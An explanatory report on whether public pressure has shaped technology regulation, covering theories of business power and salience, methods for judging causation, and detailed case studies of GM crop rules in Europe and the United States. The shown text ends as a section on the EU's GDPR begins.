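# Evidence on whether public pressure has changed how technology companies are regulated

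## How public pressure becomes law, and how to tell whether it made the difference

Public pressure is organized or widely voiced concern that people direct at officials through campaigns, protests, petitions, ballot measures, mass comments and votes. Over the past three decades, people have used it to demand laws on genetically modified crops, the personal data that companies collect, children's use of social media, how internet providers handle traffic, and most recently artificial intelligence and the data centers that run it. Governments met some of these demands with binding rules, meaning statutes, regulations, orders or voter-approved measures that penalize companies for breaking them. They ignored other demands, and sometimes passed laws so mild that companies had little reason to object.

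Political scientists disagree about how much influence citizens have in such fights. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) describes two camps. Torben Iversen and David Soskice hold that voters steer economic policy in rich democracies and that business is weak. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson hold that companies turn money into political power and use it to crush their opponents. Culpepper takes a position between them, arguing that the public can beat business, but only on the few issues it is watching at any one time.

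### Routes to a binding rule

Most binding rules begin as bills in a legislature, where many people can stop them. A committee chair can decline to schedule a vote. Leaders can keep the bill off the floor, the second chamber can sit on it, and a president or governor can veto it. In the US Senate, 41 of the 100 members can block most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. In the European Union, generally only the European Commission can propose a law, and both the elected Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, must agree to it. In Britain, a government with a secure majority in the House of Commons can pass nearly any law it wants, so campaigners there mostly try to persuade ministers and the governing party's own members.

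Public attention can sometimes make legislators stop blocking a bill they oppose. Culpepper gave an example in an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* In 2010 Republican senators were filibustering the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform after the financial crisis. Senator Carl Levin, who ran an investigations subcommittee with the power to demand documents, obtained about two million emails from the bank Goldman Sachs. In some of them, staff disparaged mortgage securities that the bank was selling to its own clients, and Levin questioned its executives about these emails at a public hearing. Culpepper says the Republicans disliked the bill as much as before but let it through within days because none of them wanted to defend Goldman Sachs on television.

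Voters in about half the US states can pass a law without the legislature or the governor through a ballot initiative, a proposed law that citizens place before voters by petition. In a large state, the petition often needs hundreds of thousands of signatures, which takes either a big volunteer organization or a rich sponsor. Opponents can outspend the sponsor on advertising, and judges can strike the measure down after it passes. Sometimes the threat of an initiative is enough to make legislators act. Culpepper told Grossmann that California's legislators passed a privacy law in 2018 because they expected an initiative on the subject to win and preferred a law they could amend later.

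Legislatures also leave much of the detail to agencies, such as the Federal Communications Commission in the United States. A US agency must normally publish a draft rule, let anyone comment on it, and answer the significant objections before it issues the final version. It may adopt a rule that most commenters oppose if it gives adequate reasons. The people who can block a rule are the agency's own commissioners, whom the president appoints; Congress, which can repeal a recent rule if the president agrees; judges who find that the agency exceeded its legal powers; and the next administration, which can undo the rule by the same procedure.

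Campaigners who have lost everywhere else can still sue if an existing law gives them grounds. Some statutes contain a private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company directly. Without one, they must usually wait for a public prosecutor or regulator to act. Judges care less than legislators about the size of a protest, so campaigners in court rely mostly on money and persistence. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems spent years in litigation over the terms on which companies could send Europeans' data to the United States. Companies also use the courts, often more effectively, because a single judge can suspend a law that took a legislature years to pass.

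Local government is the most accessible route for public pressure. A county board that controls building permits can refuse a data center after one crowded meeting. But the company can apply in a neighboring county, and the state legislature can take away the board's power. This is called preemption, and Congress can do the same to the states.

Gorwa (2024), in *The Politics of Platform Regulation*, treats public demand as necessary but not sufficient for a new rule. Governments also need what Gorwa calls the power to intervene: regulators with enough staff and expertise to check on large companies, institutions that permit the rule, and a political culture that accepts it. A small country with strong public demand but a weak regulator may settle for asking companies to act voluntarily.

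### Why officials defer to business, and when they stop

Culpepper calls his theory of why companies so often get the rules they want "quiet politics". He developed it in a 2011 book on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of the target's managers. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, recounts that France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan adopted very different takeover rules, but each country's rules were the ones that managers of large firms preferred. Which party governed did not explain the differences.

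Companies can shape regulation when voters are not paying attention to it. Culpepper defines an issue's salience as its importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues, and takeover law normally has almost none. Legislators writing such a law need to know how it will affect companies, and managers have that knowledge. Managers also have staff to send to every meeting, and reporters who rarely cover the subject call them for explanations. Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, adds that when voters do not care about an issue, taking the companies' advice is the safe choice for legislators, because it is unlikely to disrupt the economy and voters reward politicians for a healthy one.

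Officials often go further and hand the drafting to insiders. In 1997 the Netherlands set up the Peters Committee to write a voluntary code of good corporate practice. A former chief executive chaired it, and companies and the stock exchange had seats, but the unions had none. The committee produced forty recommendations, which Dutch companies ignored. Finance scholars cite the committee as a failure of self-regulation. Culpepper thinks it gave managers what they most wanted, since their takeover defenses survived.

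This business influence depends on public inattention. When an issue becomes salient, officials fear losing office over it. Managers know as much as they did before, but officials now also look for information from people outside the companies. Ambitious legislators see a chance to win votes, and business reporters find it worthwhile to learn the technical details. Culpepper writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

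Change often starts with a trigger event, such as a leak, a death or a scandal. Culpepper and his co-author Taeku Lee, a Harvard political scientist, argue that many people already hold a vague discontent with large companies, and that a scandal makes them angry about the same thing at the same time. They tested part of this by showing real news stories about corporate scandals to some of the nearly 70,000 people they surveyed. Lee told Grossmann that those who read the stories wanted more regulation than those who did not, fairly consistently across countries and industries. Lee had expected stories that focused on victims to have a larger effect, but they mostly did not. Supporting regulation in a survey is very different from voting for it, though, and someone still has to have a proposal ready. Culpepper and Lee find that reform nearly always needed a policy entrepreneur, a person who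 had pushed one solution for years, and usually an ally in office to advance it.

Business can win even when an issue becomes more salient to the public. Culpepper's 2021 article gives the example of a highly salient popular initiative for an inheritance tax in Switzerland. Business associations said the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms, the press took up the theme, and opinion turned against the initiative. Salience can also fail to produce a shared demand for a law, as it did after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Republicans and Democrats agreed that its founder was guilty of fraud, but left-leaning outlets mostly blamed weak regulation, while right-leaning outlets mostly blamed his character. Culpepper now thinks that salience helps the public only when people are getting broadly the same news.

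### Measuring attention, and what newspaper counts miss

Researchers usually measure salience by counting newspaper articles. Pollsters seldom ask about one bill month after month, and nobody can survey the justices of the US Supreme Court about the cases they care about, so *Measuring Issue Salience* (Epstein and Segal, 2000) proposed press coverage as a substitute. *How to Measure Public Demand for Policies* points out that politicians also read the press to gauge the public mood, so coverage is part of how public pressure reaches them as well as a way to measure it.

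Rossi's study of European privacy law is a good example of the method. He used search terms in five languages to find articles published between January 2012 and March 2014 in leading newspapers from the five largest EU countries. Once he had removed duplicates and false hits, he found that coverage tripled after Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance. He used several papers because any one of them favors stories near its headquarters, reflects its editors' politics, and may not resemble the rest of the press.

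How much the choice of newspaper matters depends on the issue. Atkinson, Lovett and Baumgartner (2014), in *Measuring the Media Agenda*, counted stories on 90 topics in 12 American news outlets, going back as far as 1980. For topics that were covered heavily or in occasional surges, coverage rose and fell together across outlets, so one prominent newspaper could stand in for the others. For topics that rarely made the news, such as food safety and school prayer, trends in coverage differed between outlets. This makes the theory of quiet politics hard to test, because a test needs accurate counts from the quiet period, when counts are least reliable.

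Article counts indicate how much people are reading about an issue, but not whom they blame or whether they will remember it on election day. When Kempf (2026) pressed Culpepper on this in *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, he answered that the correlation between media attention and public attention is neither one nor zero. Reporters also copy each other, so coverage can grow out of proportion to the event. And they write about whatever officials are doing, so a bill's progress may cause a rise in articles. One remedy in *How to Measure Public Demand for Policies* is to count only claims made by people outside government.

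### Would the law have come anyway?

A protest may have had no effect on a law that follows it. The same disaster can prompt both the protest and the bill. Ministers may have decided on the law before the campaign began. Campaigners have limited money, so they choose issues where they are already likely to win. Companies sometimes want a law, for instance to replace many differing state rules with a single weaker one.

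The counterfactual effect of public pressure, which measures whether it made a difference, is the probability of a rule with the pressure minus the probability without it. If a bill has a 40% chance of passing under pressure and would have had a 25% chance otherwise, the effect is 15 percentage points.

Suppose public pressure raises a bill's chance of passing from 25% to 40%. Out of a hundred such bills, forty pass. If pressure never sinks a bill that would otherwise have succeeded, 25 of those forty would have passed anyway, and the campaign made the difference in the other 15, or 37.5%. So when such a bill becomes law after a loud campaign, it is more likely than not that it would have become law without one. Nor does a bill's failure show that the campaign had no effect, since the other sixty fail even though pressure raised their chances by more than half. If a bill already has a 95%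 chance of passing, a campaign can add at most five percentage points.

Nobody observes both probabilities for the same bill, so researchers estimate them. Within a single case, the main tool is process tracing, in which the researcher checks the order of events, documents and votes against rival explanations. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) describes four tests, which differ in whether a claim must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to establish it. The last column of the table applies them to the claim that the Goldman Sachs hearing ended the filibuster of Dodd-Frank. The second half of that column describes evidence a researcher would hope to find.

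| Test | If the claim passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | Newspapers covered the hearing heavily |
| Hoop | Still possible, unproven | Ruled out | Republicans were still blocking the bill when the hearing opened |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker | A senator's private note from that week gives the hearing as the reason for standing down |
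| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and rivals ruled out | Ruled out | Full records of the Republicans' deliberations, which settle whether the hearing or something else moved them |

The claim passes the hoop test on Culpepper's account. He also reports that the senators' objections stayed the same, which counts against the rival explanation that they had come to like the bill. His account does not rule out another explanation, that a filibuster on behalf of banks, two years after a banking crisis, would have collapsed within weeks anyway. If so, the hearing affected when the law passed and perhaps how strict it was, but had little effect on whether it passed.

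Process tracing seldom yields certainty. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, warns that doubly decisive evidence is rarely available. In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends newer work that treats the tests as matters of degree and combines them using Bayes' rule. For example, a researcher who gives a claim even odds, then finds a document four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, should raise the claim's probability to 80%. Collier also notes that rival explanations are sometimes compatible, so a scandal and a sympathetic minister can both have been causes. Testimony needs particular care, because campaigners like to take credit for a law and politicians like to say they listened. Scholars also tend to trace cases where something happened. Lee concedes that the average effect across all corporate scandals might be small, and says that he and Culpepper set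 out to learn what is possible rather than what is typical.

### Four questions for every case

Whether public pressure caused a regulatory outcome is a separate question from what the outcome was. The outcome can be judged by whether a government adopted a binding rule, whether the rule kept what campaigners had asked for, whether officials enforced it, and whether it lasted.

Many accounts stop at the first question, which is the easiest to answer. Answering the second requires comparing the final text with the original demand, since opponents who cannot defeat a bill will try to amend it. *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* reviews the categories of the sociologist Claus Offe, who reserved the term "substantive" success for decisions that match a movement's demands. Enforcement depends on a regulator with money and the will to use it, or on a private right of action.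 Laws can also be weakened later, as Dodd-Frank was. In 2018 Congress and President Trump exempted another group of banks from some of its requirements, and one of those banks, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023. Culpepper expects this pattern, in which a strict law passes after a scandal and slowly erodes once the public has moved on.

A company's voluntary change does not count as a binding rule, even when it is a real improvement prompted by public anger, because the company can reverse it without asking anyone. American regulators can sometimes punish a firm for deceiving customers about its published promises, but the firm remains free to withdraw them. Gorwa describes companies joining a voluntary scheme, walking back their commitments once it suits them, and meanwhile gaining time as demand for a law fades. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) found experimental evidence that voluntary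 programs can reduce this demand. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, they told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programs. Fairly modest programs led all three groups to want less stringent regulation, though only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

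## Genetically modified crops and food in Europe and the United States

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, usually by adding a gene from another species. Most GM crops that farmers grow survive a particular weedkiller or produce their own insecticide. American farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996, and the seed companies, above all Monsanto, expected to sell them in Europe too. By 2018 American farmers were growing more than 70 million hectares of GM crops a year, while farmers in the European Union grew about 0.1 million.

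Labeling rules also diverged. European law requires a label on food made from GM crops, including oil and sugar with no detectable modified DNA. In the United States, voters in four states rejected labeling between 2012 and 2014. Vermont's legislature passed a labeling law in 2014, and two years later Congress overrode it with a milder one.

Charlie Harrison studied the European campaign against GM crops to learn whether protests could bring about a pause in AI development. The study drew on 70 to 80 hours with the literature and a survey of six expert historians. Harrison discloses having joined several AI protests, which is a reason to look harder at any finding that protest works. Official documents support most of the chronology but cannot settle the causal claims, which rest on Harrison's reading of other people's research.

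### How European opinion turned

European governments regulated GM crops before most of their citizens had heard of them. Groups such as the German Greens had questioned the technology's safety since the 1980s, but politicians and the public took little notice. In 1990 the EU adopted a directive (a law that each member state must write into its own legislation) that required companies to get approval for every GM product they wanted to sell. Approvals then came regularly. According to *Question and Answers on the regulation of GMOs in the EU*, a European Commission briefing reprinted by Times Higher Education, the EU authorized 18 genetically modified organisms (GMOs) for commercial release after the directive took effect in October 1991.

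In March 1996 the British government admitted, after years of saying that beef was safe, that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease. The first shipments of American GM soybeans reached Europe the same year. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Harrison treats all three as trigger events, although mad cow disease and Dolly had no logical connection to GM food. Officials who had been wrong about beef were now vouching for imported soybeans, and campaigners could cite Dolly as an example of scientists interfering with nature.

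Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GMOs rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Press coverage grew in the same period and became more hostile. Harrison concludes that the hostility mattered more than the volume, which on its own probably did not change people's views. If that is right, researchers who measure salience by counting articles would have missed the hostility that moved opinion.

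Protests against GM crops were small, and Harrison found none in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Activists got attention by other means, such as taking over Monsanto's headquarters dressed as superheroes or undressing at the World Food Summit. Some blocked ships, and others destroyed fields where companies and scientists were testing GM plants, often in secret, to make trials too expensive to run. Extra security for one British wheat trial cost £180,000. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though companies also had less reason to test crops that the EU was no longer approving.

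The environmental group Friends of the Earth leafleted shoppers and pressed supermarkets to drop GM ingredients. The British chain Iceland did so in March 1998, and by the spring of 1999 other major European supermarkets and food manufacturers had followed. Monsanto spent $5 million on a European advertising campaign in 1998, but companies continued to drop GM ingredients. The supermarkets' decisions were voluntary, but they gave ministers evidence of what shoppers wanted, and retailers who had already paid to remove GM ingredients had little reason to lobby for Monsanto.

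Some governments acted before the supermarkets did. The 1990 directive allowed a country to suspend an approved product on its own territory if it had grounds to think the product dangerous. Austria and Luxembourg used this clause in early 1997 against an insect-resistant maize that the EU had just approved. Agence Europe's *Previous European moratorium on GMOs deemed to have been against multilateral trade* lists six countries that eventually had such bans: France, Austria, Germany, Luxembourg, Italy and Greece. Because the first bans came a year before Iceland's announcement, Harrison thinks the supermarket campaigns reinforced a shift that had already begun.

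### The approval freeze

When the EU's environment ministers met in June 1999 to discuss revising the directive, France and Greece called for a halt to new approvals, and Italy, Denmark and Luxembourg backed them. The five governments said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labeling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. Belgium and Austria joined them later, according to a chronology in *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004), from the archive of GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM crops.

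Campaigners had allies at that meeting, as the environment ministers of France, Italy and Germany all came from Green parties that had entered coalition governments during the previous three years. Harrison considers having allies in office one of the main reasons the protests succeeded. It cannot be the whole explanation, since Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg joined the blockade without Greens in government, while Germany had a Green minister and did not join.

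Accounts of the freeze give different dates because no institution formally adopted it. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged it at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and dated it from October 1998, when the EU approved two carnations, its last GM products for years. The EU denied that any freeze existed. The WTO panel found one running from June 1999 to August 2003, according to the case summary in the US Trade Representative's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. August 2003 is when the WTO set up the panel, so it marks only the end of the period examined. Harrison has the freeze ending in 2002, but the EU approved nothing that year or the next. The first new approval came on May 19, 2004. The freeze lasted from June 1999 to May 2004, and the gap between approvals from October 1998 to May 2004.

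### How a minority of governments raised the rules for everyone

Under the 1990 directive, a company applied to one national government, which assessed the product and passed the file to the others. If another government objected, a committee of national officials voted, and larger countries had more votes. Approval needed 62 of the 87 votes, so 26 were enough to block it. The five governments held 30. A blocked application then went to the ministers in the Council, where the same five could block it again.

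The five governments had no legal veto, because the directive let the Commission approve a product by itself if the Council failed to decide within three months. During the freeze the Commission chose not to. The WTO panel accordingly blamed the five governments "and/or" the Commission, in the words of the summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental treaties. The five governments had enough votes to make approval awkward, and public opinion made the Commission unwilling to overrule them.

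The national bans put pressure on the companies. EU approval was valuable because it opened every member state's market at once, but after six countries banned approved products, a company could win approval and still be unable to sell its seeds in France or Germany. Harrison argues that this patchwork led firms to support common European rules, even strict ones. Governments with strict rules had no reason to compromise, since they could keep their bans and withhold their votes indefinitely. The common rules therefore ended up close to the position of the strictest countries.

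The European Commission proposed the labeling and tracing rules in 2001, and the Parliament and Council adopted them in 2003. A 1998 regulation had required labels on foods made from GM soy and maize only if a test could detect modified DNA or protein. The 2003 laws covered all food and animal feed made from GM crops, even if no modified DNA or protein was detectable, and required each business in the supply chain to tell the next that a product was GM. They exempt accidental traces of up to 0.9% of an ingredient.

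These laws took effect in April 2004, and the freeze ended a month later with the approval of Bt11, an insect-resistant sweet corn from the Swiss company Syngenta. The procedure had not changed. The committee failed to reach a majority on December 8, 2003, according to Times Higher Education's *State of play on GMO authorisations under EU law*. The Council also deadlocked, but this time the Commission used its power to approve the corn, according to Scott's *Euro GM moratorium ends*. *Commission give the green light to GM crop*, from the EU research news service CORDIS, reports that the health commissioner David Byrne called the corn as safe as any conventional maize and its sale "a question of consumer choice". The labels had made it politically acceptable for the Commission to use a power it had held throughout the freeze.

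### Protectionism, food scandals and culture as rival explanations

The governments that went to the WTO said Europe was protecting its businesses, according to a news report in GMWatch's *WTO's decision on GM foods in Europe did not cover safety issues*. European maize growers benefited from the freeze, because American shipments contained varieties that the EU had not approved. But European livestock farmers relied on imported soybeans, and the EU had approved Monsanto's GM soybean in 1996 and went on importing it. Protecting European industry would also have meant helping Syngenta and the Franco-German company Aventis, which sold GM seeds themselves. Harrison found no alliance of convenience between environmentalists and protectionists, and concluded that farmers who joined the campaign had important motives besides money. The WTO panel found no breach of the rules against disguised trade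 barriers, but this is weak evidence against protectionism, because the panel treated the freeze as a procedural delay to which those rules did not apply.

Food scandals are a stronger rival explanation. Mad cow disease had discredited food regulators across Europe, and a few weeks before the June 1999 meeting Belgium disclosed that farm animals had eaten feed contaminated with dioxin, a toxic chemical. The scandals might have made ministers more cautious about food even without protests against GM crops. But if the scandals alone were responsible, opposition should have been highest where they did the most damage. Britain was the center of the mad cow epidemic, yet in 1999 opposition there was 30 points lower than in Greece, which the disease had barely touched, and Britain did not join the blockade. The scandals also gave people no particular reason to worry about GM crops rather than,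 say, pesticides. Campaigners made that connection, but they had been making the same case for a decade with little success, so the protests probably needed the scandals as well.

Others credit a European culture of precaution, but Europe's institutions offer a better explanation. Harrison cites research showing that the United States was the more precautionary of the two on various hazards from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, and a 2013 study that found no significant difference when averaged across technologies. A lasting cultural trait also doesn't easily explain why the EU approved 18 GMOs in seven years and then none for more than five. The 1990 directive gave national governments in Europe a vote on every product, while federal agencies made the decisions in the United States. One study that Harrison cites found that citizen groups and companies in Europe each got what they lobbied for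 about 60% of the time, compared with 40% for citizen groups and 89% for companies in the United States.

It also helped the protesters that shoppers had little to lose, since GM crops made food slightly cheaper at best. Harrison notes that people were much more favorable to the same technology when it produced medicines. Scientists broadly agree that the GM foods on sale are as safe as other food, and Harrison accepts that Europe regulated them too heavily. The campaign's success is evidence that public pressure can work even when most experts disagree with it.

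On balance the protests probably changed the outcome, but they depended on scandals, voting rules and sympathetic ministers that campaigners did not create. Harrison estimates that the protests raised the probability of the freeze by 30 to 50 percentage points. Europe was already labeling some GM food by 1998, so some form of labeling would have existed without the protests. The extension of labeling to refined products owes more to the pressure, because it was one of the conditions for ending the freeze.

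### Europe since the freeze

The WTO panel ruled on September 29, 2006 that the freeze had caused undue delay, and found such delay for 24 of the 27 products the complainants had listed. It also ruled against every national ban it examined, because the governments had not based them on proper risk assessments. The panel did not consider whether GM products were safe. Approvals had resumed two years earlier, and EU officials told Agence Europe that an interim version of the report was "largely of historical interest". The United States asked for permission to retaliate in January 2008, then agreed a month later to suspend the arbitration. USTR still lists the dispute as pending.

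Many governments kept resisting GM crops. In June 2005 environment ministers rejected the Commission's proposals to lift the national bans. A 2015 directive made bans much easier to impose by allowing a country to prohibit the growing of a GM crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy. Governments no longer had to claim a danger to health or nature, a claim the WTO panel had found unsupported. By that October, 17 member states had opted out, along with regions of Belgium and Britain. Only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, is still grown commercially in the EU, mostly in Spain. But European farmers feed their animals millions of tonnes of imported GM soy a year, and the law requires no label on the resulting meat, milk or eggs.

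Campaigners also won in court. Newer gene-editing methods can make small changes at a chosen point in a plant's DNA without adding a gene from another species, and plant breeders hoped that the GMO rules would not apply to these methods. The Confédération Paysanne, a French farmers' union, and several other groups argued that the rules should apply, and in July 2018 the EU's highest court agreed. National governments then asked the Commission to study the new methods. It published the study in 2021, and in 2023 it proposed looser rules for plants produced with them.

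Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in December 2025 and adopted the law on June 17, 2026. It covers gene-edited plants and plants that receive genes from a species they could have bred with naturally. The law divides these plants into two categories, as Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* explains. Plants with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will need only a check that they qualify. The law will then treat them like conventional plants, and food made from them will need no GMO label. Plants with more extensive changes remain under the GMO rules, which require risk assessment and authorization. At Parliament's request, the lighter category excludes plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticide, the two traits that dominated the crops of the 1990s. *European Parliament Approves New Rules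 for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*, from ISAAA, a nonprofit that promotes crop biotechnology, reports that organic farmers may not use gene-edited plants of either kind and that countries may still ban cultivation of the more heavily altered ones.

The law entered into force on July 16, 2026 but will apply only from July 17, 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the old GMO rules. Opponents are contesting the law in the meantime, and in September 2026 the EU courts published two challenges, one by Slovakia and one by German organic plant breeders and others. Slovakia's government sued after more than 300 organizations, experts and public figures urged it to, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*.

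The campaign group GMWatch describes the result as mixed in its *Review 606*, from October 2026. It says industry has failed to roll back the restrictions on existing GMOs but has won looser rules for new ones, first in Britain and then in the EU. Culpepper's pattern, in which strict laws erode once the public has moved on, therefore fits only in part. More than twenty years after the labeling laws were passed, they still apply to the products that caused the protests, but they apply less fully to newer techniques that the protesters of 1999 had not heard of.

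### Four American votes on labeling

In 1992, with little public attention, the US Food and Drug Administration announced that foods from GM crops did not differ from other foods in any way that required a special label. Polls later found that about nine in ten Americans wanted labels, but bills to require them failed in Congress and in most state legislatures. Campaigners in western states therefore turned to ballot initiatives.

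| State and year | Yes | No | Spent in favor | Spent against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2012 | 48.6% | 51.4% | about $9 million | about $46 million |
| Washington, 2013 | 48.9% | 51.1% | about $8 million | about $22 million |
| Colorado, 2014 | 34.5% | 65.5% | about $1 million | about $17 million |
| Oregon, 2014 | 49.97% | 50.03% | about $8 million | about $21 million |

Opponents, mostly seed and food companies, spent about $106 million across the four campaigns, and supporters spent about $26 million. In California, polls by the University of Southern California and the *Los Angeles Times* showed support falling from 61% in September 2012 to 44% in late October, while most of the advertising ran. Opponents said that labels would add hundreds of dollars a year to a family's grocery bill, mocked the measure's exemptions, and warned of frivolous lawsuits, since the proposal would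 have let anyone sue a company without having been harmed. Few of the advertisements argued that GM food was safe. As with the Swiss inheritance tax, the issue drew a lot of attention, but business still persuaded enough voters that the proposal would hurt them.

Spending alone does not explain the results. Opponents of labeling spent about $14 per vote cast in Oregon and less than $4 in California, and won narrowly in both. Companies tend to give more where they expect a close vote, which makes it hard to separate the effect of money from that of a competitive race. The only heavy defeat was in Colorado, where supporters had almost no money. In Oregon the margin after a recount was 837 votes out of about 1.5 million, so a small difference in the campaign could have changed the result.

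The companies did not want to be seen funding the opposition. In Washington State, the Grocery Manufacturers Association, a trade group, collected money from members including PepsiCo, Nestlé and Coca-Cola and gave about $11 million to the opposition campaign in its own name. The state's attorney general sued the association for hiding the donors. A judge imposed an $18 million penalty, which the state supreme court upheld in 2022, more than eight years after the vote.

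### Vermont's law and the federal law that replaced it

Vermont has no statewide ballot initiative, so campaigners had to persuade legislators. A coalition of consumer, farming and organic food groups lobbied for years, and in April 2014 the legislature passed a labeling law by 28 votes to 2 in the Senate and 114 to 30 in the House. The governor signed it in May. The law required manufacturers and retailers to put words such as "produced with genetic engineering" on the package from July 1, 2016, or face a penalty of up to $1,000 a day for each product. It exempted restaurant meals and products from animals that had eaten GM feed. Connecticut and Maine also passed labeling laws, but these were to take effect only if enough neighboring states passed similar laws, which never happened.

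Food companies sued over Vermont's labeling law, and in 2015 a federal judge declined to suspend it. A national manufacturer cannot easily keep separate packages for a state of fewer than 650,000 people. In early 2016 Campbell Soup and General Mills said they would label their products nationwide.

The companies also went to Congress. In July 2015 the House of Representatives voted 275 to 150 for a bill that would have forbidden state labeling laws and kept labeling voluntary. In March 2016 a similar bill won 48 votes in the Senate on a motion to end debate, 12 short of the 60 it needed. Vermont's law took effect on July 1. Six days later the Senate voted 63 to 30 for a compromise that overrode state laws but made disclosure mandatory nationwide. The House agreed, and President Obama signed the bill on July 29, when Vermont's law had been in force for four weeks.

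The order of events is good evidence that Vermont's labeling law changed federal law. Bills for mandatory labels had failed in Congress for more than a decade, and supporters had too few votes to pass one. But they had enough to keep the Senate from overriding Vermont's law, and companies urgently wanted that override once the law's deadline had arrived. Companies might eventually have sought a uniform federal rule to prevent other states from copying Vermont, but that motive too would have come from the campaigns. Without Vermont's law, a mandatory federal rule in 2016 would have been very unlikely. AI companies have since sought similar federal preemption of state AI laws.

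The 2016 federal law gave campaigners much less than they had won in Vermont. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the law's terms in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (2025). The law defines a "bioengineered" food as one that contains modified genetic material, and it left the Department of Agriculture (USDA) to work out the details. Manufacturers may disclose bioengineered food with text, a symbol or a digital link such as a QR code, which shoppers have to scan with a phone. The law exempts restaurants and very small manufacturers, and it forbids any state requirement that differs from the federal standard. Knowingly failing to disclose is illegal, and USDA can audit a company's records, but it cannot recall a product for a missing disclosure and has no authority to impose fines.

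USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service wrote the detailed rule. It asked for public comment on whether refined products such as sugar and oil should need a disclosure if common tests could no longer detect modified genetic material in them, and received about 14,000 comments. In December 2018 the agency decided that such products did not need one, which exempted many foods made from GM maize, soybeans and sugar beets. It also required the word "bioengineered" in place of the familiar "GMO" or "genetically engineered". Its own study had found that QR codes would not give shoppers adequate access to the information, but the agency kept them because the law listed them as an option, and added disclosure by text message. Compliance became mandatory on January 1, 2022.

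### The federal rule in court

Retailers and campaign organizations sued in July 2020, including Rural Vermont, a farmers' group from the coalition behind the state law. The American Farm Bureau Federation and two sugar beet associations joined the government's side. Sugar producers had an obvious interest in keeping refined products exempt. The trial judge found the QR code and text message provisions unlawful but left them in force, and rejected the other claims.

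On October 31, 2025, the Ninth Circuit gave the plaintiffs most of what they asked for. It held that the agency made a legal error by generally excluding highly refined foods, because it had ignored other powers Congress gave it to decide which foods count. It also told the trial judge to strike down the QR code and text message provisions for the future. The plaintiffs lost their challenge to the term "bioengineered," which the court considered reasonable. The decision is already prompting companies to change their labels, according to *Natural Grocers v. Rollins*, an analysis from the Food and Drug Law Institute.

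Zimmerman (2026) reported in August, in *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling*, that USDA will have to rewrite its standards by 2028. The new rule could extend disclosure to a large share of processed food, although the agency can still decide how much bioengineered material requires disclosure. If the rule does extend disclosure that far, American labels will come closer to Europe's, a decade after Congress overrode Vermont's labeling law. Campaigners will have won that change through a lawsuit over the text of a weak federal law, at a time when labeling was getting far less public attention than in 2012.

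### Outcomes on both sides of the Atlantic

Enforcement is the hardest of the four questions to answer, because companies avoided the European rules by selling very little food that would need a GMO label. This suggests that they expected the label to reduce sales. Shoppers in Europe seldom see the label, and inspectors have few to check. In the United States, GMO products are widely sold, and USDA relies mainly on complaints, record audits and publishing its findings.

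| Question | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Did a government adopt a binding rule? | Yes: national bans from 1997 and EU labeling laws in 2003. The freeze was binding in practice, but no law established it. | Voters refused in four states. Vermont adopted a law in 2014 and Congress in 2016. |
| Did it keep what campaigners asked for? | Largely. Labels cover refined food, and farmers grow almost no GM crops, but imports for animal feed continue. | Vermont's law did. The federal law kept mandatory disclosure and dropped the plain wording and penalties. |
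| Did officials enforce it? | Yes for the freeze, with no approvals until May 2004. Retailers mostly avoid products that need the label. | Weakly: USDA can audit records but cannot fine companies or recall food. |
| Did it last? | Yes for older GM crops. Looser rules for many gene-edited plants apply from July 2028, unless the courts annul them. | Vermont's law lasted four weeks. The federal law remains, and USDA must rewrite its rule by 2028. |

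## The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. It requires companies to have a legal ground, such as consent, for using personal data, and gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them and often to have it deleted. It also applies to companies outside Europe that sell to people in the EU or track their behavior there. National data protection authorities enforce the law and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, the Parliament and the Council adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since May 25, 2018.

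As with GM food, campaigners benefited from an event they had not caused. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked about American and British surveillance of the internet. The usual account is that the leaks saved the regulation from industry lobbyists. Researchers can test this account better than most, because activists obtained dozens of the lobbyists' position papers and thousands of pages of EU governments' confidential negotiating documents.

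### A strong draft before the leaks

The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive that arose in much the same way as Europe's rules on GM crops. Rossi, drawing on work by the political scientist Abraham Newman, writes that authorities in countries with privacy laws threatened to block the flow of personal data to countries without them. Governments that wanted a single European market therefore accepted common rules. After the directive passed, the authorities could no longer make this threat, but they kept a joint committee that advised the Commission.

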